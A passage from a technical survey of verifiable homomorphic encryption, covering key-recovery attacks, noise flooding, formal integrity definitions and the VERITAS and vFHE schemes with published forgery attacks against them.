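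An attentive client could notice the attack on an ordinary key, because it would reject about three results in five. Two thirds of the coefficients are non-zero and fail the first test, and half of those also fail the second. The server can make the rejections less suspicious by adding each query to an honest result. The client then gets the correct answer whenever the test passes, so the service just seems unreliable.

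Bian and colleagues recommend that the client respond the same way whether or not a result passes its check. If that isn't feasible, the client should limit how many times it reacts per key and watch for unusually many rejections. They agree that verifiable homomorphic encryption would stop the attack, since the server could not prove that its made-up ciphertexts came from the agreed computation. However, they consider it too slow for most deployments.

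### Shared results and noise flooding

CKKS is vulnerable even when the server follows the protocol. Li and Micciancio (2021) showed in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* that someone who only sees decrypted results can recover the key. As a toy example, if the client publishes the unrounded value 131, an observer who knows that the exact answer is 128 learns that the error is 3. This gives the observer the same kind of linear equation as before, without any failures.

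Li and Micciancio tested the attack on five libraries with calculations such as averages and variances, and often recovered the key within seconds. In one of their examples, a group of hospitals uploads records encrypted under a shared public key and releases statistics to researchers. Those statistics could expose every patient's record even if they were harmless in themselves. The security definition IND-CPA doesn't cover this case, so Li and Micciancio introduced a new one, IND-CPA-D.

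The standard remedy is noise flooding. Before releasing a result, the key holder adds fresh random noise, much larger than the original error, so that the observer can no longer work out the error. Lee, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games*, checked the security proof with a proof assistant. Flooding raises the attacker's chance of winning the IND-CPA-D game above its IND-CPA level by at most

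√(qn) / 2γ,

where q is the number of released results, n is the number of noisy values in each, and γ is how many times wider the added noise is than the bound on the original error. With 1,024 results of 65,536 values each, keeping this below one in a million requires γ to be about four billion. The added noise then covers about 32 more bits of each answer than the original error could. The client can compensate with larger encryption parameters, but they make everything slower.

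Most libraries responded to the 2021 attack. *Application-Aware Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, by Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues, reports that OpenFHE, HElib and HEAAN added flooding, Lattigo added rounding, and Microsoft's SEAL added a warning against sharing decrypted results. To limit the noise they add, libraries often estimate the error of a typical computation instead of the worst case. Guo and colleagues exploited this in OpenFHE. They had the library estimate the error for a sum of many independent ciphertexts, then added one ciphertext to itself many times. Independent errors partly cancel, so 10,000 of them add up to about 100 times a single error, while 10,000 copies of the same error add up to 10,000 times that error.

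Alexandru and colleagues call this misuse, because the library was set up for a different computation. They propose defining security only for a declared class of computations. That is reasonable when everybody is honest, but a malicious server has no reason to stay within the declared class. Brzuska and colleagues note that, so far, the library's users have to enforce this limit themselves.

*HE-OFT* (2026), a system for jointly fine-tuning a model under encryption, shows how the noise can be too small in practice. Its participants decrypt together, each adding noise to their share. The security argument requires this noise to be much larger than the noise already in the ciphertext, but the implementation uses only eight times the noise of a fresh encryption, a value taken from the library's tests. The paper acknowledges that an attacker could exploit this gap through repeated queries to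 recover the key.

Exact schemes are immune only if decryption almost never fails, because only a correctly rounded answer gives an observer no new information. Cheon, Choe and colleagues showed this in *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes*. They broke OpenFHE's default version of BFV by adding an encryption of zero to itself until the noise reached the digits that hold the message. For TFHE-rs, a widely used TFHE library, 256 failures were enough to find the key. They simulated these failures, because with default settings a failure occurs about once in 2⁴⁰ bootstraps, which would take about 300 years on one processor thread.

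Flooding protects only the results of honest computations. In the October attack, the client rejects a slot because it contains 4 when the limit is 1. Hiding that difference would require noise of about 3, which would make the client reject honest results too.

### How realistic the premises are

Nobody seems to have measured how often real FHE clients react visibly to bad results. Bian and colleagues describe, for example, a client that decrypts class scores, finds one out of range and repeats the request. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe a customer who pays per computation and demands a free rerun when the answer is wrong. They also describe an encrypted database that returns a row count with its rows, and a client that repeats the query if the two don't match. Viand and colleagues think such reactions are often unavoidable because most applications involve many requests.

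These scenarios are plausible because software ordinarily retries after an error. The output rules that catch hardware faults also create this signal if the client requests a new result whenever a rule fails. But a client that shows every answer to its user without checking it, and never contacts the server about it, reveals nothing directly.

*Privacy-Preserving High-Resolution Image Gradient Computation Based on Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) argues that chosen-ciphertext attacks fail against its system because the client never sends decrypted results to the server. This argument holds only if the decrypted results also never affect whether the client retries, complains or stops, because the October attack uses only the client's reaction to them.

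Uniform technical responses may not be enough either, because clients act on predictions. In the fraud detector, a dishonest server could make the "legitimate" score depend on one coefficient of the key. An accomplice could then pay by card and see whether the bank blocks the payment. The attack would be slow, because each payment would reveal at most one bit. But the bank can't treat every payment alike without giving up fraud detection.

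Changing keys limits how much the server can collect about any one key. Li and Micciancio caution that no number of decryptions is safe for every scheme, because for any limit k they can construct a scheme that survives k decryptions and breaks completely at k + 1. For CKKS, the query counts of the October attack give a rough idea of how often to change keys. A new key every 1,000 requests would come well before the attack breaks an ordinary key, but too late to protect the sparsest key tested. Each change also requires uploading new evaluation keys. At Belfort's 45 GB per key, that would add an average of 45 MB to every request.

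Checking a result before decryption is better in principle than checking it only afterward, because the client can reject a bad result without using the secret key. The server then learns from the rejection only that the check failed, which it already expected if it was cheating. Even an early check has to restrict the server's inputs as well as its operations, or the server can still set w₁ to zero and pass.

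Despite these attacks, the honest-but-curious assumption is useful because it also fits someone who copies the server's disks or an employee who reads its logs. Neither sends altered results to the client. Cheon and colleagues consider IND-CPA sufficient when only the person who encrypted the data and the key owner can access the confidential data.

The client's data stays private even if the server is dishonest, as long as the server never gets any feedback, because IND-CPA security already allows the attacker to compute anything from the ciphertexts. For example, a hospital might send one batch of records under a new key and never let the server learn anything about the answers. The server could return wrong predictions, but it would not learn what was in the records.

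## What a guarantee of integrity has to say

A definition of verifiable homomorphic encryption has to cover correct results as well as privacy, and cryptographers haven't agreed on one. Cheon and Jang (2025) write in *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* that the precise definition is unclear, and they use a modified version of the one Viand and colleagues proposed in 2023. The 2023 definition is a good place to start because it separates four properties that earlier definitions combined.

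### Five algorithms and four properties

Let f be the function that the server should compute and x the client's input. The function is public, and any public data that the server adds, such as published weights, counts as part of it. A verifiable scheme consists of five algorithms:

1. KGen(f) → (pk, sk). The client generates a public key, which includes the evaluation keys, and a secret key.
2. Enc(x) → (c, τ). The client encrypts its input and gets a ciphertext c and a tag τ.
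3. Eval(c) → (c′, τ′). The server computes f on the ciphertext and returns an encrypted result with its own tag.
4. Verify(c′, τ, τ′) → 1 or 0. The client accepts the result on 1 and rejects it on 0.
5. Dec(c′) → y. The client decrypts the result.

A tag is whatever extra data the check needs. If the server supplies a succinct proof, τ′ is the proof and τ is the client's copy of c. The check must use τ so that the server can't reuse an old result.

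Correctness and completeness concern an honest server. A scheme is correct if an honest result always decrypts to the right answer:

Pr[Dec(c′) = f(x)] = 1.

It is complete if an honest result always passes the check:

Pr[Verify(c′, τ, τ′) = 1] = 1.

Soundness concerns a dishonest server. The attacker chooses x, receives c and τ, and returns any c′ and τ′ it likes. For every efficient attacker,

Pr[Verify(c′, τ, τ′) = 1 and Dec(c′) ≠ f(x)] is negligible.

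In other words, forgeries practically never succeed. A probability is "negligible" if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the security parameter, which the designer sets and which controls the key sizes. The definition lets the attacker choose the input, even though inputs ought to stay secret, because a server may know or guess some of its clients' inputs and the check has to work for those too.

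Security concerns privacy. In the two-message game from the previous section, let b be the random bit that decides which message the attacker receives in encrypted form, and g the attacker's guess. For every efficient attacker,

|2·Pr[g = b] − 1| is negligible.

An attacker who guesses blindly is right half the time, which makes the expression 0. The game is the same as IND-CCA1, except that the attacker gets decryptions only for results that pass Verify.

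Four deliberately silly schemes show how far apart these properties are:

| Scheme | Correct | Complete | Sound | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FHE with a check that always accepts | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ordinary FHE with a check that always rejects | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No encryption; the client computes f(x) itself and compares | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Empty ciphertexts that always decrypt to 0; the check always accepts | No | Yes | No | Yes |

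The scheme that always rejects is sound because no wrong result passes, and secure because the attacker never gets a decryption. The scheme with empty ciphertexts is secure because they contain nothing to steal, and if its check always rejected, it would be sound but not correct. So none of these properties implies another. Viand and colleagues make this point about earlier work on IND-CCA1 schemes, which protect the data but do not ensure that the answer is right.

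Completeness and soundness together imply correctness, except with negligible probability. Soundness applies to an honest server too, because it counts as one of the possible "attackers". An honest server's results always pass the check, and wrong results almost never do, so its results are almost certainly right.

### Rare failures and approximate answers

Real schemes can't guarantee correct results with probability exactly 1. TFHE, for example, very occasionally corrupts a message. Cheon and Jang therefore require only that honestly computed results decrypt correctly and pass the check with probability at least 1 − δ, for some negligible δ.

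CKKS needs a larger change because its answers are never exact. For approximate schemes, Viand and colleagues replace Dec(c′) = f(x) with

‖Dec(c′) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest error that honest computation can cause. They also require the underlying scheme to be IND-CPA-D secure, which plain CKKS is not. They write that the switch to approximate answers has no effect on the rest of the definition, but soundness has to change as well. Under the original formula, every honest CKKS result would count as a forgery, since it passes the check and differs slightly from f(x). The sensible repair is to count only errors above ε.

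A server can then shift a result by up to ε without breaking the guarantee. With a tolerance of 0.01, it could change fraud-detector scores of 0.004 and −0.004 to −0.004 and 0.004, which reverses the decision. The same shift would not change the decision for the transaction in the first section, which had scores of about 16 and −17.

### When the server has private weights

If the model owner keeps its weights w secret, the server computes f(x, w), and the client can't say which answer is right. Viand and colleagues therefore replace the condition Dec(c′) ≠ f(x) in the soundness formula with "no w exists for which Dec(c′) = f(x, w)". A passed check then means only that some weights would give this output.

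That can be an almost empty statement. Take a classifier with two inputs and a single score,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b,

where a positive score means "legitimate". The client's input is (2, 1). The promised model has weights 3 and −4 and a bias b of 1, so the correct score is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3. A dishonest server sets both weights to 0 and the bias to −3, and the client reads −3, which means "fraud". Weights that give −3 certainly exist, because the server has just used them. The same trick works for any other number. No result is wrong in the sense of the formula, so even a check that always accepts is sound.

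Deep networks have the same weakness if the last layer has a free bias, because setting that layer's weights to zero cancels everything the earlier layers computed. Viand and colleagues describe a similar problem outside neural networks, in which a client privately searches a server's database. The server could leave out particular Wikipedia articles and still prove that it ran the search correctly on the database it used.

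The remedy is a condition φ that the weights have to satisfy. How much it helps depends on the condition:

- Suppose φ limits both weights and the bias to the range from −4 to 4. The server's trick still works, and any score between −16 and 16 remains possible for this input.
- Suppose φ also requires the model to classify two test records correctly, giving (1, 0) a positive score and (0, 1) a negative one. The promised model scores them 4 and −3. The zero-weight model now fails, because it gives both records −3. But weights of −1 and −3 with a bias of 2 score the test records 1 and −1, and they still give the client's input −2 − 3 + 2 = −3.
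- Suppose φ accepts only weights that match a fingerprint, or commitment, that the server published beforehand. If the published weights are the promised ones, only the score 3 passes.

The range limit does little for the prediction, but it protects the secret key by preventing the server from causing decryption failures with oversized weights. In the construction that Viand and colleagues propose, the server proves that its weights come from a permitted set, chosen so that every permitted combination of weights and input decrypts properly. Checking φ under encryption instead, as part of f, would waste time because the server knows its own weights and can deal with them in the proof.

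The soundness formula that Viand and colleagues print for this case doesn't make clear that the same weights have to meet both requirements. Written out fully, it should be:

Pr[Verify(c′, τ, τ′) = 1 and no w exists with both φ(w) = 1 and Dec(c′) = f(x, w)] is negligible.

When the weights are identified only by a fingerprint, the server has to prove that it *knows* weights that match the fingerprint and produce the score, not just that such weights exist. The fingerprint is far shorter than the weights, so countless other sets of weights share it. Nobody can find them, but some would probably produce the forged score. Cryptographers define this knowledge using an extractor, an efficient program that has full access to the prover's internal state and can recover the weights w from any prover that passes the check. If an extractor exists, no server can pass without knowing suitable weights.

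*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a weaker guarantee for unencrypted inference. Its "other-model soundness" means the client can detect a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the intended one. This covers a server that runs a much worse model to save money, and the weaker goal helps cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds. It might not cover a server that adds a rule to approve one merchant's fraudulent payments and changes nothing else.

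### Malicious and covert servers

Soundness as defined so far holds against a malicious server, which will try anything. Some checks aim only at covert adversaries, who cheat unless they run a noticeable risk of getting caught. In the version that Cheon and Jang use, the client has to detect any deviation from the protocol with probability at least ε. (This ε has nothing to do with the CKKS error.)

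A client that can repeat the computation might do so for a random tenth of its requests. This isn't sound against a malicious server, because a single forgery goes undetected 90% of the time. But a server that forges 20 results has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of being caught. A company that would lose its customers if it were caught might find that risk too high.

Whether the risk of getting caught deters cheating depends on who is cheating and what happens after a failed check. An intruder who has broken into the company's server has no reputation to protect. Even the company can blame a failed check on a faulty chip, and the client usually can't prove otherwise. If the client just repeats the request, the attacker loses almost nothing by getting caught, and the rejection may even help the attacker recover the key.

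### Who can check, and when

Viand and colleagues' definition lets the client use its secret key to verify a result. They consider this natural, because only the holder of the secret key can decrypt the answer and benefit from knowing that it is right. If several parties share the key, they must already cooperate to decrypt and can verify together in the same way.

Other definitions let anyone check the result. In *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024), which uses attested hardware, the client verifies a signed transcript with the server's public key. *Maverick* (2026) defines a public check for a narrower task, multiplying a client's encrypted vector by a matrix that the server knows. Such checks are useful in a dispute because an auditor or a court can repeat them without the client's secret key.

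A public check also leaks less than a secret one, because the server can run it before sending the result and so learns nothing new when the client accepts or rejects. With a secret check, each verdict may reveal something about the secret. Viand and colleagues' definition allows the attacker to see as many verdicts as it wants, while Cheon and Jang's allows none. A scheme could therefore be sound under Cheon and Jang's definition and still fail once the server has seen enough verdicts.

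The order of verification and decryption matters too, but the five algorithms don't specify it. Verify has both the encrypted result and the secret key, so it may decrypt the result internally. It has to do so if the evidence is itself encrypted, as when the client hides a check value inside the ciphertext. Cheon and Jang point out that the client can verify proofs generated within the encrypted computation only after decryption, which is too late to prevent attacks that exploit decryption errors. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* specifies that the client decrypts only if the check has passed.

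Such an early check would have rejected every altered ciphertext in the attack on the toy cipher, because none came from the agreed computation.

An early check cannot rely on the ciphertext alone. *HE-OFT* proves this for a system in which several clients jointly train a classifier under encryption and must cooperate to decrypt anything. Suppose the server submits an encrypted row of the classifier's weights and calls it a prediction. If nothing else a client sees depends on the hidden message, the client will help decrypt the weights as readily as it would a real prediction. With four classes, the whole classifier fits into one ciphertext, so one such request could reveal it. The clients therefore need evidence of which function the server evaluated.

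### Private inputs, models and circuits

Security protects the client's input x from the server. To protect the weights w from the client, Viand and colleagues add a property called server privacy, meaning the returned ciphertext and tag reveal nothing about w beyond what the output reveals. If two sets of weights give the same output for x, even a client with the secret key can't tell which set the server used. Their printed formula applies to any two sets of weights, but it can hold only when both sets give the same output.

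They assume that the client generates its keys and encrypts its input honestly, because they believe that requiring proof of this would add too much overhead.

Server privacy doesn't limit what a client can learn from the outputs. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) does not claim to keep its model confidential. The values a client can observe in that system divide the network into shallow segments, and a determined client could recover each segment's weights with a regression that takes little compute. *Cerium* (2025), a system for encrypted inference on several graphics processors, assumes that the model's architecture is public and does not address model theft or malicious servers. In such systems, "private inference" means that the input is private.

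A stricter property, circuit privacy, hides the function f itself. If the server keeps f secret, a guarantee of correctness means almost nothing because, as with the free bias, any answer is the correct output of some function. Viand and colleagues say a proof that the ciphertext is well formed is still worthwhile, because it prevents key recovery. If the client supplies the secret function, the guarantee still holds in full, since the client knows which function it asked for. In either case the server has to run a universal circuit, which takes a description of another circuit as input, and this is far too slow for most applications.

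### What checking may cost

None of the four properties limits the client's work. If f is public, the client could check a result by decrypting its own input, computing f(x) and comparing. This is perfectly sound, but it makes the server superfluous. Definitions of outsourced computation therefore usually add a requirement such as

time(Enc) + time(Verify) + time(Dec) < time(f),

where time(f) is the time the client would need to compute f on its own unencrypted data.

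The fraud detector doesn't meet this requirement even without a check, because encryption alone takes nearly 40 times as long as running the unencrypted model. But its users can't run the model locally because they don't have the weights. In such cases the requirement can be dropped, and the check only has to be fast enough for the application. The client may also accept a slow check if it later audits a few results, when nobody is waiting for the answer.

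The requirement does matter when the client has the model and outsources the computation to save effort. Walter notes in *What Have SNARGs Ever Done for FHE?* that a client saves essentially nothing if it has to read the whole function and all its inputs for each check. (A SNARG is a succinct proof that does not require the prover to know a solution.) Many proof systems avoid this by compressing the function once, in advance. The compression takes about as much work as one computation, but the client can reuse the result for every later input, which suits a model that answers many queries. The server could also compress the function and publish the result. Anyone, such as a competitor, could then repeat the work and expose a cheat, which would deter covert adversaries.

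### Tying a result to its inputs

Viand and colleagues said that their construction, ordinary FHE plus a proof of correct evaluation, was IND-CCA1 secure. Walter reports that Manulis and Nguyen showed in 2024 that it isn't. The proof shows that the server computed correctly on some input ciphertext, but in the IND-CCA1 game the attacker can make up that ciphertext.

An attacker can present as an input the made-up toy ciphertext from the previous section, which decrypts to the first number of the key. The attacker then applies a function that leaves the ciphertext unchanged, such as multiplication by 1, and truthfully proves that it did so. The check passes, and decryption reveals part of the key.

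The attack fails if the client keeps the ciphertexts it sent and checks the proof against them. The attack is a danger when the key holder can't do this check, for instance when several hospitals encrypt records under a shared public key and the server passes the encrypted records on.

Manulis and Nguyen (2024), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Beyond IND-CCA1 Security*, close the gap with vCCA, security against verified chosen-ciphertext attacks. Their idea is to link every result to the original input ciphertexts. Formally, an extractor has to recover from any valid result c′ a function g and properly encrypted inputs c₁, …, cₖ such that

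Dec(c′) = g(Dec(c₁), …, Dec(cₖ)).

In the version of the game Walter uses, the attacker may ask for decryptions even after receiving the test ciphertext, as long as both candidate messages would give the same answer. Manulis and Nguyen describe vCCA as the strongest known notion that an FHE scheme can achieve.

They also show how to upgrade any IND-CPA secure scheme. The client protects each fresh ciphertext against tampering by encrypting the message twice in the public-key version or adding a message authentication code in the secret-key version. The server then supplies a succinct proof that it computed on such ciphertexts. Either version can use a public or a secret check. The method works for schemes with bootstrapping, which nobody had previously made even IND-CCA1 secure.

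Walter objects to the overhead. The server has to prove both its computation and that every input passed its own validity check, and the method needs succinct proofs with special properties that most practical systems lack. Walter also considers it very useful to check for one specific function, whereas vCCA only requires the server to use some function from an allowed family. If that family includes multiplication by −1, a server can reverse the fraud detector's scores without violating vCCA.

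Walter's alternative, semi-active security (IND-SA), assumes that the client encrypts its own inputs, stores the ciphertexts and knows the function. An attacker who submits a result must name the function and the stored ciphertexts it claims to have used, and the client verifies this claim before decrypting. Ordinary FHE plus a SNARG meets this definition, which is strictly between IND-CPA and vCCA in strength. IND-SA neither implies IND-CCA1 nor follows from it.

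| Definition | What the result must come from | What the attacker may see |
|---|---|---|
| Viand and colleagues | The agreed function, with some permitted weights | Verdicts, and decryptions of accepted results |
| Cheon and Jang | The agreed function | No verdicts or decryptions |
| Manulis and Nguyen (vCCA) | Any allowed function of properly encrypted inputs | Decryptions that would be the same for both test messages |
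| Walter (IND-SA) | A named function of ciphertexts that the client stored | Decryptions that would be the same for both test messages |

For a client that sends its own data to a public model, IND-SA seems the best match, and it avoids the overhead of vCCA. But it covers only exact schemes with secret-key encryption, and the client has to know f. This rules out most encrypted neural networks, because they use CKKS, which is approximate. Many also have private weights, so the client doesn't know f.

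The 2026 survey *Systematic Review on Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* derives its own definition from an analysis of integrity faults. It presents verifiable FHE as a novel concept, three years after Viand and colleagues defined it. In principle, the 2023 definition already covers the two faults that the survey singles out. The condition φ covers incorrect inputs, and soundness covers a wrong algorithm. However, a definition does not guarantee that an efficient scheme can meet it, and the survey finds significant gaps in both theory and practical deployment.

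## Check values hidden among the encrypted data

A client can test a server by including inputs whose correct outputs the client already knows. Suppose a bank keeps ten old card transactions with the fraud detector's correct scores, mixes them with 90 new ones, and sends the whole batch encrypted. The server can't tell which transactions are old. If it reverses every score, the bank finds ten wrong scores and rejects the batch. But if the server reverses only one score, the bank has a one in ten chance of detecting it.

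To catch a single forgery reliably, the client has to tie the check values to the data so that the server can't change one without disturbing the other. Several designs do this with far less work than succinct proofs require, but in 2025 Cheon and Jang found ways to forge results under some of these designs.

### Authentication codes that survive computation

The tag described in the first section, a message m multiplied by a secret number k, works for addition but not for multiplication. Multiplying the tags of x and y gives k²xy, so for the formula xy + z the server gets k²xy + kz. The client can't check this because it sees only the sum xy + z, not xy and z separately. The tag also isn't tied to a particular input, so the server could compute on last week's record and still return a valid tag.

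Homomorphic authentication codes solve both problems. Each input gets a name, such as "patient 17, blood pressure, 3 May". A pseudorandom function (a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key) turns the name into secret check data. The client can recalculate this data at any time without keeping the input. Gennaro and Wichs designed one such code, and Catalano and Fiore designed another that uses polynomials.

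These codes were difficult to combine with encryption. *Verifiable Encodings for Secure Homomorphic Analytics* (Chatel, Knabenhans and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first attempt, by Fiore and colleagues, supports only quadratic functions on a restricted version of the BV scheme. A single square activation reaches that limit. The method also can't handle relinearisation or rotation, and without rotation a server can't do most matrix products on packed data.

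Later designs put the check values into the message before the client encrypts it. Ciphertext maintenance doesn't change the message, so the check values stay intact.

### A checksum with secret weights

*vFHE* (Lou, Santriaji and colleagues, 2023) builds on the checksums that protect matrix products against hardware faults. A cheating server can get past a plain sum by making matching changes, so the client uses a sum with secret random weights instead. Lou and colleagues call the result a blind hash.

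For the earlier matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 5), the weights 2 and 5 give the check row 2·(3, 1) + 5·(1, 5) = (11, 27). Multiplying all three rows by the matrix with rows (8, 3) and (7, 2) gives (31, 11), (43, 13) and (277, 87). The client confirms that 2·31 + 5·43 = 277 and 2·11 + 5·13 = 87. If the server adds (8, 3) to the first row of the result, it has to add (16, 6) to the check row to pass this check, but the weight 2 is hidden from the server.

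One extra row adds little computing time when the matrix is large. For matrices of size 64 under BGV, the server's time rose from 2,078 to 2,124 milliseconds, and the client's from 57.3 to 58.5.

Lou and colleagues argue informally that the method is secure and consider one attack. If the server obtains the data matrix and the check row, it can invert the matrix and calculate the weights. To prevent this, they recommend using matrices that are not square, which have no inverse, or adding a secret error to the check row.

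The server can get around the check more simply, because the client never uses the second matrix in it. If the server multiplies everything by −1, it returns (−31, −11), (−43, −13) and (−277, −87), and the weighted sums still match. They would also match if the server used the weights of a model that needs less computation. The client could prevent this by multiplying its own check row by the promised weights and checking that the server returned exactly 277 and 87 for that row. This takes much less work than the full product, but the client has to know the weights.

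Activation functions are another obstacle. Lou and colleagues write that the server may apply any arithmetic function, but a weighted sum still matches the data only after linear steps. For example, with the same secret weights, the values 3 and 1 have the check value 2·3 + 5·1 = 11. Squaring changes the data to 9 and 1, whose weighted sum is 23, but changes the check value to 121. *DataSeal*, a related system by Santriaji and colleagues, also covers neural networks, but only if the client knows what the server computes.

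### VERITAS: copies and check values side by side

Chatel and colleagues wanted to verify every operation that BFV and BGV support, including rotation and bootstrapping. Their open-source library, VERITAS, offers two encodings for the client's data. The first, replication encoding, follows the approach of Gennaro and Wichs.

Suppose the client wants the square of m = 4, with all arithmetic modulo 17. It chooses two secret check values, v₁ = 9 and v₂ = 6, and encrypts the vector

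(v₁, m, m, v₂) = (9, 4, 4, 6).

The server squares all four slots at once and returns (13, 16, 16, 2), since 81 and 36 leave the remainders 13 and 2. The client has already calculated 13 and 2. If those values are in the right places and the other two slots agree, it accepts 16 as the answer.

To make the client read 8, a server has to put 8 in both middle slots and leave the outer ones unchanged. The client picks the arrangement at random and keeps it secret, so a guess is right one time in six. In most of their tests, Chatel and colleagues use 64 slots per value, half for copies and half for check values. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose which 32 slots hold the copies.

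The method needs a function whose outputs are hard to guess. If the fraud detector returned only a label, most random check inputs might well be labeled "legitimate", and the server could fill every slot with that label. VERITAS therefore excludes functions whose output an attacker could guess more than a third of the time. If all the check results are equal, the client adds an input to the function. Its real value is 0, so it doesn't change the answer, but its check values are random and make the check results differ.

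### VERITAS: a line through the message

Polynomial encoding, the second method, adapts Catalano and Fiore's code. The client draws a straight line that passes through the message at Y = 0 and through a check value at a secret point Y = α. With m = 4, a check value of v = 9 and α = 3, again modulo 17, the line is

4 + 13Y.

At Y = 3 this gives 4 + 39 = 43, which leaves the remainder 9. The client encrypts the coefficients 4 and 13 separately. To square the message, the server squares the whole line and gets

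16 + 2Y + 16Y².

The client decrypts the three coefficients. At Y = 0 the polynomial equals 16, which is the answer. At Y = 3 it equals 16 + 6 + 144 = 166, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. The client expected 13, because 9² = 81 leaves the same remainder.

To forge a result, the server has to change the polynomial's value at 0 but not at α, so the difference between the forged and honest polynomials must be zero at α. A polynomial of degree 2 has at most two zeros, so a server that doesn't know α succeeds with probability at most 2/16 in this example. With the 56-bit modulus used in most of VERITAS's tests, the chance is about one in 2⁵⁵.

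A fresh value takes two ciphertexts instead of 64, but the polynomial grows as the server multiplies. Squaring a polynomial doubles its degree, so seven squarings in a row turn a line into a polynomial of degree 128. Chatel and colleagues offer two ways to limit this growth:

- In **polynomial compression**, the server first commits itself to an answer. It then sends a short digest of the polynomial, with its coefficients evaluated at a random point, instead of all the coefficients. The client receives two ciphertexts, whatever the degree.
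- In **re-quadratization**, the server sends the two highest coefficients back to the client during the computation. The client decrypts them, folds them into the lower coefficients with the help of α, adds random masks and encrypts the result again. A polynomial with five coefficients shrinks to three, but the client has to stay online.

### What VERITAS costs

The better encoding depends on how full the ciphertexts are and how many multiplications follow one another. These are the server's times on one processor thread:

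| Task | BFV without a check | Replication encoding | Polynomial encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a rider with the nearest of 32 drivers | 0.5 s | Almost unchanged | 1.8 s |
| Predict disease risk from 32,768 genetic markers | 1.9 s | 22 s | 6 s |
| Search 512 encrypted domain names | 30 s | 1,500 s | 2,500 s, or 120 s with re-quadratization |
| Recognise a handwritten digit | 13 s | Almost unchanged | About 40 to 50 s |

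In the ride-hailing test, the copies fit into slots that would otherwise stay empty. The genetic data already fill a ciphertext, so replication turns one ciphertext into 64 and increases the upload from 6.3 to 404 MB. With polynomial encoding, the upload is only 13 MB. The domain search uses seven successive multiplications, which make the polynomial long, and without re-quadratization the server sends back about 131 times as much data as before.

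The digit test uses the MNIST collection of handwritten digits and a small neural network with a convolutional layer, a square activation and a fully connected layer. A model provider uploads the network's encrypted weights. Without a check, the client takes 1.6 seconds to encode and encrypt an image as 25 ciphertexts, the server takes 13 seconds to classify it, and decryption takes a third of a second. Replication encoding less than doubles the client's preparation time, and decrypting and checking the answer takes 0.6 seconds in total. With polynomial encoding, the client has more ciphertexts to decrypt. Compression reduces them to two but makes the server's work take about eight times as long.

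These timings don't include applying the function to the check values. With 64 slots per value, someone has to run the network on 32 sets of check values without encryption. For the fraud detector, that would take about 32 × 0.5 = 16 milliseconds. But a client that can run the network 32 times could run it once on its own record and wouldn't need the server. Chatel and colleagues answer that the client can do this work in advance or leave it to another party that doesn't collude with the server. They also point to cases where the client doesn't have all the data.

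The genetic test is such a case. A medical institution uploads encrypted weights, and the patient can check the result without seeing the weights themselves, knowing only their names, because the names determine the check values. However, whoever encodes the weights needs the secret key behind the check values. If a company runs its own model on its own server, as the fraud detector's owner might, the server could use this key to forge results. Replication and polynomial encoding also require exact integers, while most encrypted neural networks use CKKS, whose arithmetic is approximate.

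Chatel and colleagues assume that the server never learns whether a result passed, because the client has to decrypt before it can check. They propose a strict remedy in which the client sends a fixed number of requests at regular intervals, some of them dummies, and then starts again with a fresh system.

### Forging a result without finding the copies

Cheon and Jang showed that a server can get around replication encoding, which relies on the server being unable to tell which slots hold the copies. The server can locate the repeated values while they stay encrypted and use their positions without learning them.

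The trick relies on a theorem of Fermat. Modulo the prime 17, every number other than 0 gives 1 when raised to the 16th power, and 0 stays 0. So 1 − (a − b)¹⁶ equals 1 if a and b are the same and 0 if they differ. This formula uses only subtraction and multiplication, so a server can evaluate it on encrypted numbers. Applied to the vector (9, 4, 4, 6), the forgery works like this:

1. The server rotates the vector by one place to get (4, 4, 6, 9) and subtracts this from the original. The result is (5, 0, 15, 14).
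2. It raises every slot to the 16th power and subtracts the result from 1. This gives (0, 1, 0, 0), which marks the slot whose right-hand neighbour holds the same value.
3. It rotates this vector back by one place and adds the two versions. The sum, (0, 1, 1, 0), marks both copies of the message.
4. It computes the honest squares, F = (13, 16, 16, 2), and the results it would rather return, say the doubled values G = (1, 8, 8, 12).
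5. It multiplies G − F by the marker vector, adds F, and returns (13, 8, 8, 2).

The client finds 13 and 2 where it expects them, sees that the other two slots agree, and accepts 8 as the square of 4. The server has seen only ciphertexts. If the copies aren't next to each other, the server can repeat the comparison at other distances.

According to Cheon and Jang, the forgery always succeeds under fully homomorphic encryption and takes only linear time. The encryption hides the positions of the check values, as Chatel and colleagues' proof requires, but it also lets the server compute with those hidden positions. In their proof sketch, Chatel and colleagues therefore conclude too quickly that a server cannot cheat if it cannot distinguish the check values from the data.

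To carry out the attack, the server needs the evaluation key for rotation by one place, which VERITAS itself doesn't need because it always moves data by whole blocks of slots. The server must also be able to do a long chain of multiplications. With a 56-bit prime in place of 17, raising a number to the required power takes about 55 successive squarings, far more than the digit network uses. A client could block this attack by withholding the rotation and bootstrapping keys and choosing parameters with just enough levels for the agreed function. However, this wouldn't restore the security proof, and it would rule out the deep networks for which the client most needs bootstrapping.

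### Forging the polynomial

Polynomial encoding has no copies to find, but Fermat's theorem defeats it as well. The server computes the honest polynomial F and a polynomial G for the answer it prefers, and combines them into

H = G + (F − G)·Y¹⁶.

At the secret point Y = 3, the factor Y¹⁶ equals 1, so H equals F and the check passes. At Y = 0, the factor is 0, so H equals G and the client reads the false answer. This works for every possible secret point α, because α can't be 0.

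In the example, F is 16 + 2Y + 16Y². If the server again wants to double the message instead of squaring it, G is twice the original line, which is 8 + 9Y. The combination is

H = 8 + 9Y + 8Y¹⁶ + 10Y¹⁷ + 16Y¹⁸.

At Y = 3 this gives 8 + 27 + 8 + 30 + 144 = 217, which leaves a remainder of 13, as the client expects. At Y = 0 it gives 8.

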